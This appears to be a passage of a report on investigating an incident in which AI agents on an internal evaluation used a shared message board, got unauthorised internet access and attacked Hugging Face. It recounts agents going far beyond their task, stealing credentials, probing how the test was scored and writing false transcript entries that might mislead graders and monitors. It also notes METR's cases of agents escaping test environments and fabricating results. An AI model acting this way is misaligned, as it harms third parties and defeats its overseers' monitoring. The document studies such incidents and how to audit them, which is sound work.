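The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team had little time to read or use the final results of three of the twelve searches.

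The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have helped, since it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies.

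Both investigations ran into safety filters. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks initially hindered the team, until OpenAI gave it access without them. Hugging Face had no such arrangement when commercial models would not process its attack logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and that running this model on its own machines also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

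### What the records supported

| Conclusion | Support from the records |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Good, though AI classifiers did much of the counting |
| An internal research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% | Good; other models may account for a small fraction |
| The main events happened in the reported order | Good for events at least several minutes apart |
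| Agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their task | Fairly good; their written reasoning contains this |
| The attack was mainly a way to learn how the test was scored | Fair; it depends heavily on how one reads the agents' reasoning |
| No agent altered older entries without leaving a trace | Weak; the team found no successful case but couldn't rule one out |
| Training made the model behave this way | Not tested; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
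| The model would, or would not, do something worse elsewhere | Not tested; nobody could run it |

The last two rows matter most to anyone deciding whether a similar model is safe to use. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could no longer query it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped attack another company, but it meant the team couldn't return the model to the moment of a decision and sample its next action 200 times, or remove the message board and see what changed. The weights are still in restricted storage, so a later investigation could run these tests if OpenAI allowed it.

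### Comparing the accounts

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day the outside investigators published theirs. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, but they didn't see it beforehand and hadn't agreed to check it. Hugging Face had already published its own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

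While responding to the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a computer at another company, which the agents had used as a base, and compared them with logs from its own platform. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, gives the total as 17,613 actions.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Recovered agent logs and platform logs | Infrastructure logs, transcripts, training records | Transcripts and message board |
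| Early activity | First recovered action on 9 July, 02:28 | Internet access on 8 July, 00:06; first code run on the outside base on 9 July, 08:30 | Agents could run code on the outside base by the morning of 9 July |
| End of the attack | Last recovered action on 13 July, 14:14 | 13 July | Agents lost access on 13 July |
| Scale | 17,613 actions | Code run on 41 production machines | About 700 agents |
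| Motive | To steal test solutions | To find or steal solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

The accounts agree well on the dates of the break-in and how it ended. Their figures for its scale count different things, so they can't be used to check each other. Hugging Face's first recovered action came six hours before the first code that OpenAI reports on the outside base. Hugging Face counted test submissions as well as commands, which may explain the gap.

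Another difference is probably one of labelling. OpenAI dates the first message-board entry after a server rebuild to 16:01 on 8 July, while the outside team puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. The outside team also describes an agent that made test entries for about seven hours before it wrote to anyone, so OpenAI was probably dating the first entry and the outside team the first message.

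The disagreement about motive is more serious. Hugging Face saw that the agents had opened five customer datasets that seemed to be related to such tests and their solutions, and inferred that they wanted the answers. But an agent trying to learn how the test was scored might open the same files. The outside team had the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other. Written reasoning is weak evidence of why an agent made a single decision, but this was a pattern across many runs, and other agents acted on the messages. That makes the outside team's reading more convincing, though OpenAI had the same transcripts and still described the agents as trying to steal solutions.

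The accounts also differ on whether tampering affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed reached the logs that its graders and monitors see. The outside team found false entries in its transcripts, and its best guess was that a grader would have read those transcripts.

It is also unclear what survives of an earlier message board. OpenAI told the investigators that a move to a new server on 6 July had erased all messages on the old board. Its report says that it preserved the old server's storage, and quotes a message from 12 May. Both accounts can be true if the new server started empty and the old storage went offline. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

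### How two logs identified the attacker

On 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model was behind them, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. Its logs were good evidence of what the attacker had done, but the records that identified the attacker were held by someone else.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating an alert on their own systems found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Neither company could have made the link as firmly from its own logs alone.

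OpenAI had relevant records much earlier. In late May, a team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says it has since started monitoring agents' reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but the outside investigators hadn't agreed to check it.

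Outsiders have found further evidence in public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, reconstructs over 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from links that had stayed online for more than two months. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and said it already had the same material, but it hadn't known about this list of links. The find supports Hugging Face's account of the attack but shows that the company had not located all the evidence. The security company HiddenLayer made another reconstruction from public repositories that the agents had used. HiddenLayer describes the companies' accounts as thorough, but notes that they too are reconstructions from whatever the intrusion left in the logs.

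### Records to keep for incidents

A year before the break-in, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need. They borrowed from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators look for a chain of causes running from an organisation's practices to the final error. For AI agents they propose three kinds of cause:

- System factors are built into the agent, such as its training, system prompt or harness.
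- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent meets.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

In the claims case, the untested prompt is a possible system factor, the search timeout is a contextual factor, and the search without a year is a cognitive error. A log of the agent's actions may be enough to find the last two. To find out whether the prompt contributed, the insurer would need the old and new prompts and a way to run the agent with each.

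The records needed to explain a failure can vary widely, as two of the paper's examples show. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, which a good version history would show immediately. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial, so investigators would have needed records of all of them and a way to test them together.

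Ezell and colleagues group the necessary information into three categories. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request.

| Category | Example from the claims case | What the August investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The trace of 9 March, with full tool results | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and the message board |
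| System documentation and access | Prompts 40 and 41; the January snapshot | Answers from OpenAI's researchers, but no access to the main model |
| Information about tools | The search tool's definition and the document index | Data on request, but no direct access to the server the agents had misused |

Public incident databases rarely hold these records, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history, because reporting is voluntary and the databases rely mostly on published information. Legal reporting duties alone don't solve this, because a company can report an incident on time without having kept any of the records that would explain it.

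### How much access is enough?

METR made its own proposal in late July, just before its staff went to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track agent incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. When it made the proposal, METR had collected 44 cases of large AI companies' agents escaping from test environments, fabricating results or doing things their users didn't want.

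The August investigation fell well short of this. It was independent and had raw transcripts, but its scope left out three questions from the proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI studied the last question on its own and found that unauthorised probing of the agents' environment became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. This may well be the most useful finding about the cause, but no outsider has been able to check it.

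In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With access to the model's weights and internal calculations, which the paper calls white-box access, auditors can search for inputs that cause failures far more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability is merely hidden. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers training methods, data, documentation and internal test results, and helps auditors decide what to look for.

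The OpenAI case is unusual because the team had plenty of records from outside the model but couldn't query the main model. Access is therefore hard to rank on a single scale, because the transcripts were better than query access for finding out what happened in July but worse for finding out whether it would happen again.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that rank how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, similar to the outside testing that AI companies already commission. The highest level is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word.

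The August investigation would probably rank near the bottom, despite its unusually rich transcripts. It lasted six days, and the team had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted and included every critical step from the days before 6 July. The message test is one way to rely less on such assurances. A stronger check would be to match the transcripts with Hugging Face's platform logs action by action, because OpenAI did not write those logs.

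### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material from the public. The July records contain working attack methods and credentials that were valid until Hugging Face revoked them. OpenAI also withheld some information, including details of the agents' budgets and of how it trained the research model, to protect intellectual property. Privacy is another concern because the agents used other people's accounts. When the Swarm traces team released its data, Hugging Face asked the team to remove usernames and repository names.

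These are mostly reasons against publication, and an auditor doesn't need to publish what she reads. Casper and colleagues suggest combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor could run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, work in a secure room at the company, and sign a confidentiality agreement. The August team worked on OpenAI's premises in much the same way. Swarm traces argues against relying on secrecy for security, because much of the attack code was public before anyone outside the two companies had studied it.

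Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a redaction can remove the figure a reader needs to check a conclusion. The statement at the front of the August report is a useful compromise. Readers can't see the redacted details, but they know the investigators have seen them and whether the investigators considered them important.

Delay and cost are less convincing reasons. On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. OpenAI said assembling everything would take substantial extra time, so the team continued with the data it had. Twelve days later the team received most of the missing transcripts, and the findings changed considerably. A company can answer such a request much sooner if it records the time of every action and can retrieve all the runs of one evaluation.

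Voluntary access also puts pressure on the investigators. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to the records would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.
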